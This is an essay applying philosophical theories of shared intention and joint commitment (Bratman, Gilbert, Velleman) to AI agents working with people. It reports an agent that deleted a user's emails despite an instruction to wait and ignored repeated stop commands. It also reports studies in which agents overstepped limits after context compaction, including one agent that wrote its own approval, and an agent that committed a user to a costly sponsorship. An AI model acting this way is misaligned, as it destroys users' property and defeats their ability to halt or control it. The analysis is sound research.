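# What shared intention requires of an AI collaborator during a task

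## A task done together, and how partners come apart midway

Agents have a shared intention when they intend to do something together, rather than do the same thing side by side. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase share an intention, unlike two neighbours who happen to use the staircase at the same moment. Philosophers of action have studied what makes the difference, especially since the late 1980s, and computer scientists soon used their answers to build programs that could work as a team. People who carry out a task together rely on each other to keep the same goal, fit their plans together and speak up when something changes. Many of them now hand part of the task to an AI agent, a language model that works over many steps using tools such as files, browsers and messages.

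### The inbox that was too large

In February 2026, an arrangement of this kind failed halfway through. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects a language model to email, calendar and other services. It had handled a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then used it on her real email, telling it to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

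The agent started deleting messages. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one it had labelled a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February except the messages on a list to keep. Yue ran to the computer that hosted the program and killed its processes.

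Nearly everything public about the case comes from Yue's own posts, and accounts of the damage vary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", and Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, describes how it came up on the main stage of a trade fair in Barcelona the following week.

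A language model works only from the text in its context window, which has limited room. An agent fills the window quickly. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent reasons over the conversation so far, calls a tool, observes the result, appends each step to the context and begins again. Every email it opens therefore takes up room. When room runs short, the software around the model shortens the history, which is called compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction*, the program replaces the older conversation with a summary and keeps recent messages unchanged. Yue believes that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the summary lost her instruction to wait. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the instruction was only in the chat. OpenClaw also has a memory file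 whose contents survive compaction, but the instruction was not in it.

This is plausible, though Yue was not sure. When another user suggested that a standing instruction had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, might have missed one, and had not worked that part out. The agent told her that she was right to be upset, that it had now saved her rule to memory, and that the mistake would not happen again. This does not help much, because a language model can produce an apology like that from the complaint alone.

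A human assistant would have stopped at any of Yue's messages, but the version of OpenClaw on her machine most likely did not treat them as orders to halt. Commenters told her that the program had a built-in response to a plain "stop". According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added two phrases she had typed, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", to those that halt a run.

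In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode as an experiment. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The mailbox contained about 157,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the software compacted the history into a summary once, when it passed 100,000. After that, a scripted user said things like "Keep going" but never approved a deletion. The team continued each of 20 compacted histories five times, using a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

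So compaction can produce what Yue described, though the experiment cannot show whether it did so on her machine. The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions, yet the agent left the mailbox alone in 47 of the other 75. Having the instruction in context also did not guarantee that the agent followed it. When the researchers restated it straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one it wrote its own approval and acted on that, and in another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step.

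Still, the missing instruction matters a great deal. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a comparison over 300 runs in which agents had an opportunity to overstep the limits on their authority. Shortening the history did no harm in itself, since no agent overstepped with the full history or with a compacted history that kept the limits. When the compacted history left the limits out, agents overstepped in 87% of runs.

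Summaries tend to lose the limits a user has set. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 44 real coding sessions, extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and had a language model judge which of them survived in the summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The exact rates are uncertain, since one judge model put the overall loss at 19% and a second put it at 24.5%, but the gap between the two kinds of instruction is wide. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. A model can continue without a record of a prohibition, but it may then violate it.

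Models also differ in how many rules they leave out of their summaries. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

### Strangers and dancers

For weeks on the test inbox, Yue's agent behaved just like a partner who understood the arrangement and meant to keep to it. Philosophers have a well-known case, which depends on the idea of intention, for why such behaviour proves less than it seems to.

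An intention in this sense is a settled plan, which makes it more demanding than a wish. Someone can wish both to be in Lisbon this weekend and to be at home. But if they intend to go to Lisbon, they plan how to get there and where to stay, and they rule out other plans that would get in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points out that people can still revise or drop an intention when changing circumstances warrant it.

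In 1990, John Searle asked readers to imagine people scattered about a park who each run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. They may take care not to collide, but they are not running there together. If they were instead a dance company performing a piece written for that park, they could make exactly the same movements, but they would be acting together.

Searle argued that the dancers and the strangers differ in what they intend. Each stranger intends to reach the shelter. Each dancer does too, but only as part of something "we" are doing, and the dancer's individual intention depends on the collective one. Some philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe deny that the difference must be an inner state, because they understand intention through intentional action itself rather than as an attitude behind it. Both sides can still agree that the movements alone don't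 separate the dancers from the strangers.

On Searle's view, one person can have a collective intention without a partner. I might lean on your stalled car thinking that we are pushing it together, while you are only stretching your calves before a run. I would sincerely believe that I was working with you, but I would be mistaken. Anyone who feels that an AI agent is "on board" with a project could be making the same mistake.

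People tell the dancers from the strangers partly by theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others, which lets a spectator guess that the runners are dancers before anyone explains. They also wait for something to change. If the rain stops, the strangers slow down but the dancers keep running. If one dancer falls, the others may rearrange the piece around the gap, whereas the strangers have no piece to rearrange. Two groups that look identical while things go to plan can start to behave differently at the first disturbance. The sessions of Wang and colleagues followed the same pattern, with no unapproved deletions before compaction and 30 sessions with one afterwards.

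People also disagree about whether a language model has intentions in the full sense. To a person who relies on one, it matters more whether the model's actions depend on her intentions, and continue to do so when her intentions change.

### A workshop on Thursday

Suppose Mira and an AI agent are preparing a workshop for 40 people on a Thursday, with a budget of $6,000. The agent books the room and the catering, and Mira invites the speakers. Midway through, the main speaker writes to Mira to say she can come only on Friday.

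Until then, Mira and the agent may have had different goals without either showing it. Suppose Mira wants the workshop because of this speaker, while the agent is working towards an event for 40 people on Thursday. Both goals required the same bookings until the speaker's message arrived. Now Mira thinks it obvious that the workshop should move to Friday, and the agent, if it hears the news at all, looks for a substitute who is free on Thursday.

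They might also agree on Friday but make plans that clash. The agent finds a room for the new date and spends $5,200 on it and the catering, while Mira promises her speaker $1,100 for travel. Each plan fits the budget by itself, but together they cost $6,300, which exceeds it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. Michael Bratman, whose theory builds shared intention out of individual plans, therefore requires partners to intend that their subplans mesh, so that they can carry out all of them together.

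Partners' outdated beliefs about each other cause problems even when their goal and plans would otherwise fit. Suppose Mira tells the agent that the date has moved from Thursday to Friday. An hour later, the software compacts the history into a summary that omits her message. Mira believes the agent knows about the change, but the agent continues as if she were still preparing for Thursday. She tells the speaker that the room is settled, and the agent confirms lunch for 40 on the wrong day. Both acted reasonably given what they believed the other was doing. If Yue's explanation is right, she was in Mira's position, counting on an instruction that the agent no longer had.

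A partner can also abandon part of the work. Suppose the agent finds no free room on Friday and stops searching without telling Mira, who keeps inviting people. Or Mira gives up on the workshop and forgets to tell the agent, which keeps paying deposits. Margaret Gilbert holds that someone who has jointly committed to a task cannot withdraw from it without the other's agreement. That may be too strict, but it is hard to deny that whoever stops should at least tell the other.

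The speaker's message is minor, ordinary bad news, and two competent colleagues would usually deal with it in an afternoon. What must be true of Mira and the agent, and what must each know about the other, for them to do the same? Do the AI agents that people now work with meet those conditions?

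## Shared intention as interlocking plans

In Michael Bratman's theory, the settled plans behind a person's intentions are usually partial. Someone who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month doesn't need to know yet how he will get from the airport to her house. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) argues that people with such plans are under rational pressure to fill in the details in time, to keep their plans consistent, and to avoid reconsidering them unless they learn something new.

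He conjectures that people who can plan in this way need only a little more to act together. If each has the right sort of plan about what "we" will do, and the plans refer to each other in the right way, then the ordinary pressure to be consistent will lead them to cooperate. He claims only that his conditions are sufficient for a shared intention, so some other arrangement might also be sufficient, which matters when one of the partners is a machine.

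### The conditions

Philosophers write "J" for whatever the partners do together. Bratman has adjusted his list of conditions for shared intention over three decades, and Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out the version from Bratman's 2014 book.

Each partner intends that they J. Mira and the agent, for example, each intend that the two of them put on the workshop. An agent that intended only to book a room would be finished once it had booked one. Because this agent intends the workshop, it has a new problem to solve if the speaker can't come on Thursday and the room no longer serves the purpose. Bratman avoids circularity by describing J in terms that would also fit people who merely act in parallel.

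This condition alone is too permissive. In *Joint Action*, Butterfill imagines two strangers who happen to be blocking the aisle of a plane. Each notices this, expects the other to stay put, and intends that the two of them keep blocking it. On another plane, two sisters tacitly agree to block the aisle to take revenge on a rowdy party behind them. The sisters are acting together, but the strangers apparently are not, even though each stranger intends that they both block the aisle.

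Bratman therefore adds that each partner intends the joint activity to come about partly through the other's intention. This excludes cases where one partner forces the other along. I might intend that we go to New York and plan to get us there by locking you in the trunk of my car. We would arrive together, but your intention would have played no part. The agent would come close to this if it signed a contract in Mira's name so that she could not back out of Friday's workshop.

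Someone can count on a partner's intention and still work around her plans. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) gives another case, in which I rely on your intention to go to New York but trick you into taking the train when you meant to drive. So each partner must also intend that their subplans mesh. Mira and the agent can satisfy this condition even though their plans for Friday exceeded the budget, as long as each intends a set of plans they can both carry out. Each then has a reason to cut the catering or the travel when they discover the clash. Partners whose plans fit by luck do not meet the condition if neither would do anything when the plans stopped fitting.

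The next conditions concern the persistence of the partners' intentions. Each partner believes that if both intentions persist, the partners will J because of them. Each also believes that the intentions are interdependent, meaning that each partner will keep intending the activity if and only if the other does, and this belief must be true. A trip, for example, may be no fun or impossible alone, or the partners may have exchanged promises. If Mira gives up on the workshop and the agent finds out, the agent should lose its reason to keep paying deposits.

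Partners must also be responsive to each other, both in how they fill in their plans and in what they do. If Mira raises the number of guests to 50, the agent checks whether the room is big enough. If the agent finds that the only available caterer is vegetarian, Mira tells the guests. These responses have to serve the joint activity, which rules out two soldiers fighting to the death, even though they react to each other constantly. In the 2014 version, intending to be responsive is part of having the shared intention, and being responsive is part of carrying it out.

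Finally, all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Bratman has since loosened this condition to require only that the partners' intentions be largely out in the open, where each can find out about them. How much of this knowledge a task needs is a separate dispute.

### Helping

Being a helpful partner takes more than sharing an intention. Bratman had earlier described a stronger relation, shared cooperative activity. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its three marks: the partners respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. Shared cooperative activity also excludes some kinds of coercion that are compatible with a shared intention.

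Bratman illustrates the difference with two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue. They intentionally sing a duet, but neither would help the other through a missed entry, so they share an intention without engaging in a shared cooperative activity.

In practice, doing my part and helping you do yours overlap. If I intend that we travel to Boston, then your getting there is part of what I intend. So if I know that you can't manage your luggage, I have the same sort of reason to carry a bag as I have to buy my own ticket. Bratman therefore includes a minimal readiness to help in the central cases of shared intention, and treats the singers, who lack it, as a weaker case. This readiness is limited to help that the partner needs and that is not too burdensome to give.

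Suppose the agent notices that Mira's draft invitation still gives the day as Thursday, which is wrong. The invitations are her job, and the agent can finish its bookings without mentioning the mistake. But an agent that intended the whole workshop, and not just its own half of the work, would tell her, since that takes only one message.

### Graduates, painters and kidnappers

Some of the best-known test cases were aimed at other accounts. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that a member of a group has the relevant intention if she intends to do her part in the joint action, believes that the conditions for its success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. John Searle replied with an example of business-school graduates who have all learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone through the invisible hand. Each sets out to get rich, intending in this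 way to do his part in helping humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the graduates seem to fit the definition, yet it is implausible that they are acting together.

Bratman's conditions exclude the graduates in Searle's example. No graduate's plan works through the others' intentions, none would change his plan to fit theirs, and each would carry on if the rest of the class abandoned their plans. Searle concluded that cooperation needs a special kind of intention that we cannot build out of ordinary ones, but his example does not require that conclusion if we can explain what the graduates lack.

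Bratman asks partners to intend that their subplans mesh at every level, and the two people who intend to paint one house in two different colours fail that test. But Ludwig describes two other painters, Sue and Jake, who agree to paint half a house each, working clockwise from opposite sides. They misunderstand each other slightly, and Jake starts too far along. Each paints until reaching the other's starting point, so Sue does more than half, but they still paint the house together even though their plans did not fully mesh.

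Ludwig suggests that the intention needs a margin for error, but it is difficult to say how wide it should be. He imagines two gangsters from rival families, each with orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows what the other is planning. Their plans mesh until they reach the deserted lot where each expects to overpower the other, yet they obviously don't share an intention to go to New York. It seems more useful to ask what the partners would do if they noticed a mismatch, because counting the points on which their plans agree will not distinguish the gangsters from Sue and Jake. Sue and Jake would laugh and adjust, but each gangster came to the lot to defeat the other.

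Partners can also have plans that mesh and goals that differ. Butterfill uses such a case to argue that Bratman's conditions are not sufficient for shared intention. In his case, I intend that we do one thing, you intend that we do another, and there is a way for both of us to succeed. Mira and the agent were in nearly this position before the speaker wrote, except that neither of them knew it. Bratman allows partners to have different reasons for doing the same thing, as when rival parties pass a law together, but they must agree on what they are doing. Mira may never have asked herself, until the message arrived, whether this speaker was her reason for holding the workshop or part of what she meant by "the workshop".

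### Who decides that the sofa goes up

Velleman (1997) raised a more basic difficulty in *How To Share An Intention*. He doubted that anyone could have the first item on Bratman's list, an intention that *we* do something.

1. To intend something is to settle that it will happen. Intentions differ in this from goals. An academic can apply for a fellowship and a visiting post in the same year, knowing that she can't have both, and let the institutions decide. She can't plan to take up both.
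2. A person can settle only what is up to her.
3. When two people act together, what they do is up to both of them, so neither can settle it alone.
4. So neither can intend that they do it.

Suppose two people decide to lift a heavy sofa. If each settles only whether to lift his own end and hopes the other will lift his, then lifting the sofa is just a goal they both happen to have. But if one of them settles that they will both lift it, the other has nothing left to decide. Intentions about what "we" will do therefore seem to require, in Velleman's words, "more discretion than there is to go around".

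Bratman replied to Velleman that we often intend things that depend on factors outside our control, provided we can predict them. Someone can intend to spend the afternoon tanning on the beach if she has good reason to expect sun. A partner's intention, unlike the weather, also depends on what I intend. If I know that you will keep intending to lift the sofa with me as long as I do, I can be confident that my continuing to intend this will lead to our lifting it. You can be equally confident about the effect of your own intention, and neither of us has taken the decision away from the other. Velleman conceded in a footnote that this reply refutes his objection as he first put it.

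People who work well together predict what each other will do all the time, though it may still seem odd to forecast a partner's actions. Predicting that a friend will turn up for lunch does not make her any less free to stay at home.

Velleman developed his own solution from a suggestion of Margaret Gilbert's. One person says "I'll go for a walk if you will", and the other answers "Then I will". Neither remark settles anything alone, but once both people have spoken, each has met the other's condition, and the two remarks together amount to one joint decision. They could deadlock if each waited for the other to start walking. Velleman avoids this by making each intention depend on the other person's willingness, which the remark itself supplies, rather than on the other's action.

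Critics reply that two intentions that depend on each other may still settle nothing, because both people staying home would be just as consistent with those intentions. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, adds that people hardly ever start a walk this way, and that the speakers sound as if they were "negotiating an end to hostilities".

Both solutions were designed for equals. Bratman limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, such as two people singing a duet, and excludes an orchestra with a conductor. Mira and her agent are not equals, since she can call off the workshop and it can't. Velleman grants that a boss may decide what "we" will do, so Mira can readily intend that the two of them hold a workshop. It is harder for the agent to intend this, because it doesn't get to decide whether the workshop takes place. It can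 properly have only a conditional intention to work toward the whole event for as long as she intends to hold it. That condition would be strangely guarded between friends on a walk, but some of the diplomacy Roth describes is welcome in an agent with access to someone's bank account.

### Too much for a three-year-old

The conditions describe people who have intentions about each other's intentions, and who each know that the others know about them. Small children act together long before they can think this way. Butterfill states the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: acting together helps children come to understand minds, all acting together involves shared intention, and shared intentions serve to coordinate people's plans. If the last two are true, a child would need to understand minds before she could act with anyone, so joint action could do little to teach her about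 them.

The evidence on children's planning is mixed. Butterfill quotes a study by Paulus in which children of three and five planned ahead when they worked an apparatus alone but ignored a partner's actions when they shared it. Seven-year-olds took the partner into account, improving over the trials, and adults did so from the start. However, Butterfill also quotes Warneken and colleagues, who report that three-year-olds can learn to allow for a partner in some circumstances and that five-year-olds are already quite skilful at it.

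Bratman has two answers. First, the complicated contents may be only implicit in what a person is disposed to do. Someone who just thinks "we're doing this together" may still notice when she has let her partner down, and react with what Bratman calls an "oh darn it!" response. Second, his conditions are meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so children may share intentions by other psychological means.

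Other philosophers have tried to say what those means are. Deborah Tollefsen proposed that in young children, joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and are aware of doing so, can stand in for common knowledge. On Butterfill's own weaker account, it can be enough that each agent's actions aim at the same outcome and that each expects the outcome to result from what they all do. This requires some grasp of goals but no thoughts about anyone's plans. In *Intentional joint agency* (2013), Elisabeth Pacherie defends what she calls "shared intention lite". She draws on team reasoning, in which a person asks "what should we do?" and then does her part, without first working out what the other person believes about her.

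In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow goes further and argues that creatures that do not plan, perhaps including small children and some animals, could act together in as full a sense as adults do. Their activity would lack only extension over time.

This seems a good reason to give up Bratman's conditions as an account of everything people do together, but a much weaker reason to give them up for the workshop. A toddler and her father can roll a ball back and forth without a plan because each can see what the other is doing and the game lasts only minutes. Mira and the agent work out of each other's sight for weeks, on bookings that make sense only given what the other will do later, so they most need the planning that Asarnow removes.

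### Whether an AI agent can have such a plan

Yao (2026) says in *Acting with AI* that current AI systems cannot share intentions with people. The article is about tort law, which decides who pays when someone causes harm, and Yao uses Bratman's conditions to locate the point at which a person's and an agent's plans diverged.

In one of its cases, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's analysis, Heyneman had endorsed the goal, but the sponsorship was never part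 of a plan he shared with the agent. Yao would therefore require agents to describe any irreversible or financially significant step and get the user's confirmation before taking it.

Yao holds that AI systems form no intentions about what "we" do, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. But they adjust to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of a conversation, which creates a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. The illusion leads people to trust the systems more and check them less.

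The warning about trust is sound, and Heyneman's night in Davos supports it. Yao gives less evidence for the claim about what AI systems lack, citing one work from 2004, long before any agent of this kind existed. The legal argument does not depend on this claim, because Yao uses the conditions to diagnose failures and does not ask a court to decide what a model intends. Yao's version of shared cooperative activity also omits the commitment to mutual support, which distinguishes such activity from a bare shared intention.

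Bratman's own method leads towards a rival view, held by many philosophers of mind, that a state that does everything an intention does is an intention. He explains intentions by what they do and by the norms that go with them. In Asarnow's summary, an intention settles a question, so that the agent stops deliberating and resists temptation. It also rules out incompatible options and raises the question of how to carry it out. If the rival view is right, a complete functional illusion of intention would be a real intention, and an incomplete one would be a plan with specific faults.

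Such a state might even exist in writing. Velleman argues that intentions need not be in anyone's head. A spoken or written statement can be one if it represents itself as causing an action and does cause it. On this view, the line "I will wait for Mira's approval before paying" in the agent's notes is an intention if it makes the agent wait, but not if the agent pays anyway. Similarly, when an agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment asked for confirmation while already deleting, its question did not make it wait for an answer.

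The functional standard requires more than consistent plans and accurate predictions. A planner accepts consistency as a standard and treats a clash as a mistake to correct, so an agent's response to discovering that it has overspent is better evidence of planning than a run of smooth cooperation. Bratman imagines a stranger who walks beside you down Fifth Avenue, knows exactly what you are doing, and matches his steps to yours so that you never collide, all while looking for some way to hold you up. He expects the two of you to go on walking, but he does not intend it and would do nothing to keep it going. An agent could likewise predict Mira's every move without being disposed to do anything for the sake of the workshop.

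So the functional view does not show that today's agents have shared intentions. Its advantage over Yao's blanket denial is that it gives us a way to test them. We can change Mira's goal, her plans or her willingness to continue, and see whether the agent's conduct changes to match. Mira can ask the agent to adapt in this way without first settling what a mind is. To be her partner in Bratman's sense, the agent must do the following.

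- **Pursue the joint task and not just its own part.** When a step fails or stops serving the task, it looks for another way, and it rejects actions that would defeat the task.
- **Work through the person's decisions.** It does not trick her, commit her behind her back or present her with a result that she can no longer refuse.
- **Keep its plans compatible with hers.** It checks the two against each other as both fill in the details, and repairs any clash that matters.
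- **Respond to what she does, and help.** It adjusts when she changes something, and assists with her part when she needs it and the cost is small.
- **Continue while she continues, and stop when she stops.** As Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, points out, either partner can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind alone, unlike one of Gilbert's joint commitments.
- **Keep its goal, plans and progress in the open.** She can find out what it is trying to do and how far it has got, and it makes use of what she has told it in return.

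## Joint commitment and what partners owe each other

Margaret Gilbert has argued since 1989 that people who act together owe each other their parts, so they can count on more than intentions that either could drop. Her best-known example is two people walking together.

### Jack draws ahead

*Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990) begins with Sue Jones, who is walking alone along Horsebarn Road when a man in a black cloak starts to walk beside her. They are not walking together, and that may be exactly what disturbs her. Gilbert then adds to the scene in steps. In the first, the man is Jack Smith, and he and Sue each want to keep walking beside the other, but neither knows that the other wants this too. In the next, these wishes become common knowledge, or Jack and Sue even solemnly announce them to each other.

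Gilbert argues that Jack and Sue still aren't walking together, and she shows what is missing by imagining that Jack draws ahead. If they were walking together, Sue could call to him with some impatience to slow down, and both would understand that she was entitled to. If they only have matching goals, she can predict that he will slow down, since he wants her company, and she can think him foolish if he doesn't, but those goals alone don't give her a right to complain to him.

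In Gilbert's view, a very ordinary exchange is enough to create a joint commitment. Jack coughs, asks a woman whether she is Sue Jones and whether she would mind if he joined her, and Sue says she would like some company. Each has now openly expressed readiness to take on the goal jointly with the other. Neither is bound until both have done this, and then a single commitment binds them both at once. If they had exchanged promises instead, each would have made a separate commitment.

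Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, traces the right to rebuke to this shared authorship. Sue helped to settle how she and Jack ought to behave, so when she tells him to slow down, she is demanding something that is, in a sense, hers. A passer-by who sees Jack stride off can't demand it in the same way. When Gilbert says that Jack owes it to Sue to keep pace with her, she means that Sue has the standing to demand it and to rebuke him if he doesn't.

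Authorship also explains why neither partner can withdraw alone. In Gilbert's later version, Marta and José are walking to the bank when José says he is going home. Marta may well feel that he should have asked her first, because they made the commitment together and have to cancel it together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert requires the same agreement for any significant change of plan. Partners can start out on looser terms, though. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together for as long as it suits them both, either may stop. Someone who is unable to go on doesn't need permission either, so saying "I can't" can be an effective way to withdraw, even when it is untrue.

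On Gilbert's account, an agent that couldn't find a room for Friday would need Mira's consent before it stopped looking, whereas under the formal team commitments that computer scientists have designed, the agent would only have to tell her.

Gilbert also concludes that two people can be jointly committed to a goal that neither of them has personally. The commitment requires them to act, between them, as a single person with that goal would. Marta might plan to pick a quarrel halfway to the bank so that they give up, while José plans to complain about his knee for the same reason. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank is still their collective goal.

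### Two firms bid for an order

Gilbert once presented her disagreement with Bratman through a story about a buyer. Dee, short for "the Decider", wants human-like creatures that will carry a heavy table up the steps to her house, play string quartets and play together nicely in their free time. The Bratman firm offers creatures that make plans, with each one's intention set to persist if and only if the other's does. Dee worries that a creature can cancel an ordinary intention whenever it changes its mind, so one might quit if it came to want something else. The firm can add a moral sense, but it can't guarantee which morals the creatures will arrive at, and one that followed Ayn Rand might leave whenever it felt like it.

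The Gilbert firm's creatures understand joint commitment. Each knows that it ought to carry on even when it wishes otherwise, that it cannot cancel the commitment alone, and that its partners may demand that it do its part. Dee worries that they will live in fear of each other's rebukes. The firm's representative replies that they need not rebuke each other, that helping a partner keep up often works better, and that they also owe each other this help. Dee signs with the firm.

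Gilbert wrote both sales pitches, and Bratman could add to the losing firm's. He would point to the reasons that make partners' intentions depend on each other. If the table is too heavy for one creature, each creature that keeps lifting can trust the other to do the same. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, his direct reply to Gilbert, Bratman also says that moral obligations can help. A partner who has assured you that he will turn up, and knows that you are relying on it, has an extra reason not to change his mind. But Bratman denies that such obligations are part of what a shared intention is.

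This only partly answers Dee's worry. Interdependence gives each creature a reason to stay while the other stays. But if one changes its mind, the other loses its intention too, and they leave the table halfway up the steps.

The Gilbert firm's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a joint commitment doesn't stop anyone from leaving. It gives the remaining partner grounds for complaint, but a creature could understand this and still leave. Gilbert thinks that a collective goal can motivate people by itself, as when "We are storming the Bastille" explains why I am rushing forward. That may be true of people, but someone would have to build or train a machine to act on what "we" are doing, and the Bratman firm could likewise build or train its machine to act on its intentions.

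Dee has another advantage over Mira because she isn't one of the partners. She owns the creatures and decides what they will commit themselves to, whereas Mira is both the customer and a partner. Mira wants the agent to hold to the task like a Gilbert creature if it drifts towards some other goal, but to drop it at once, as a Bratman creature would, if she changes her own mind.

### Pillagers, saboteurs and shoppers

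The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that Bratman used against Gilbert. Two people are raiding a village together, and one of them slacks off in the search for loot. It is hard to believe that he owes his partner a more thorough search, since he shouldn't be searching at all. Bratman concludes that people can act together without owing each other anything. When they do have obligations, he explains them by an ordinary moral principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon: we should live up to the expectations we intentionally create in others.

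Gilbert replies that the plunderer does owe the pillager his part, but that the obligation is not a moral one. The pillager has the standing to demand more effort, although he ought not to demand it and the plunderer ought not to comply. She holds that even people coerced into joining have such obligations. Her position is consistent, but an obligation seems rather insubstantial if nobody should fulfil it or demand that it be fulfilled.

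Gilbert has a better argument, based on how partners speak to each other. Suppose Jack and Sue only have matching goals, and Sue fails to tell him that he has drawn ahead. Jack could object that she should have realised he might rely on her, but that is a moral argument she might dispute. If they are walking together, he can be much more abrupt and just ask why she didn't say anything. Scanlon's principle explains the first complaint well, but it is less clear whether it explains why Jack can skip the argument in the second case.

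Critics also accuse Gilbert of circularity. She holds that acting together requires a joint commitment, which requires the partners to express their readiness to each other. But Jack and Sue do this in a conversation, and Gilbert counts having a conversation as something people do together, so they would need a joint commitment to talk before they could make one to walk. The regress can stop if the first signal is something a person can do alone, such as Jack's cough, and Sue can notice it without yet doing anything with him. Even so, "joint commitment" remains a basic notion in the theory, and the Encyclopedia raises the worry that it only redescribes the obligations it is supposed to explain.

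Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, argue that partners can have either a shared intention or a joint commitment without the other. In their first case, a wartime government asks for volunteers to build a bridge, and every volunteer is a conscientious objector. They all agree out loud to build the bridge as a team, but each secretly sabotages the work by losing equipment or mixing the concrete badly. By Gilbert's standards their agreement creates a joint commitment, but it seems obvious that they do not share an intention to build the bridge.

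Gilbert could answer that the volunteers were never ready to commit themselves and only said they were. Kopec and Miller therefore change the story so that everyone starts out sincere but turns against the project after learning that the war is unjust. The team still seems to have no shared intention by the end. Kopec and Miller also ask why personal intentions should matter so much when a shared intention begins and not at all afterwards.

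I find this hard to answer on Gilbert's behalf, at least as a point about intention. The saboteurs may well owe it to each other to build the bridge, but an official who wanted to know whether it would be built should ask what they intend. *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* draws the same distinction about Marta and José, who may have obligations to each other even though their actual intentions will end the walk.

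In Kopec and Miller's second case, a store manager stops two strangers and offers each a $500 gift certificate if they can bring four ice cream sundae ingredients from opposite sides of the store to a checkout within twenty seconds. The buzzer sounds before the strangers can talk, and each sprints to the nearer side, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same. They succeed, and they plainly did it together. Yet Kopec and Miller think that if one of them had wandered off to do her usual shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her, because she never agreed to anything. They suggest that readers who feel otherwise do so because $500 matters to the other shopper, and that the complaint would seem absurd if the prize were only congratulations over the loudspeaker.

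This case is less decisive. The glance back looks a lot like one person showing another that she is ready. If a shopper gave that glance and then walked off to buy milk, she might deserve a rebuke even if only congratulations were at stake.

### What other people think

Philosophers' intuitions conflict here, so several researchers have surveyed other people's. Gilbert's theory is unusually vulnerable to the results because it includes a claim about what ordinary people understand. She holds that people who act together understand that they owe it to each other to do their parts, and that they owe this because they are acting together. If ordinary people see no such connection, that claim is wrong.

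*Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (Michael and Butterfill, 2022) reviews two early studies by Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar. The first found evidence against intuitions that seemed to favour Bratman, but it did not directly support Gilbert, and respondents thought norms applied as strongly in minimal interactions as in clear cases of acting together. In the second, respondents tended to think that someone who leaves a joint activity is obliged to notify the partner but not to ask for permission, which would put ordinary opinion between Bratman and Gilbert. However, the philosopher Guido Löhr pointed out that the study asked whether people "have to" request permission but whether they "should" give notice. Someone can think that she should vote in a local election without thinking that she has to, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

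Michael and Butterfill took their story from Gilbert. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, and on the way Ned secretly decides to stop halfway. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive answers that their intention is to reach the top. Gilbert thinks Olive is right, while Bratman thinks the shared intention ended when Ned changed his mind.

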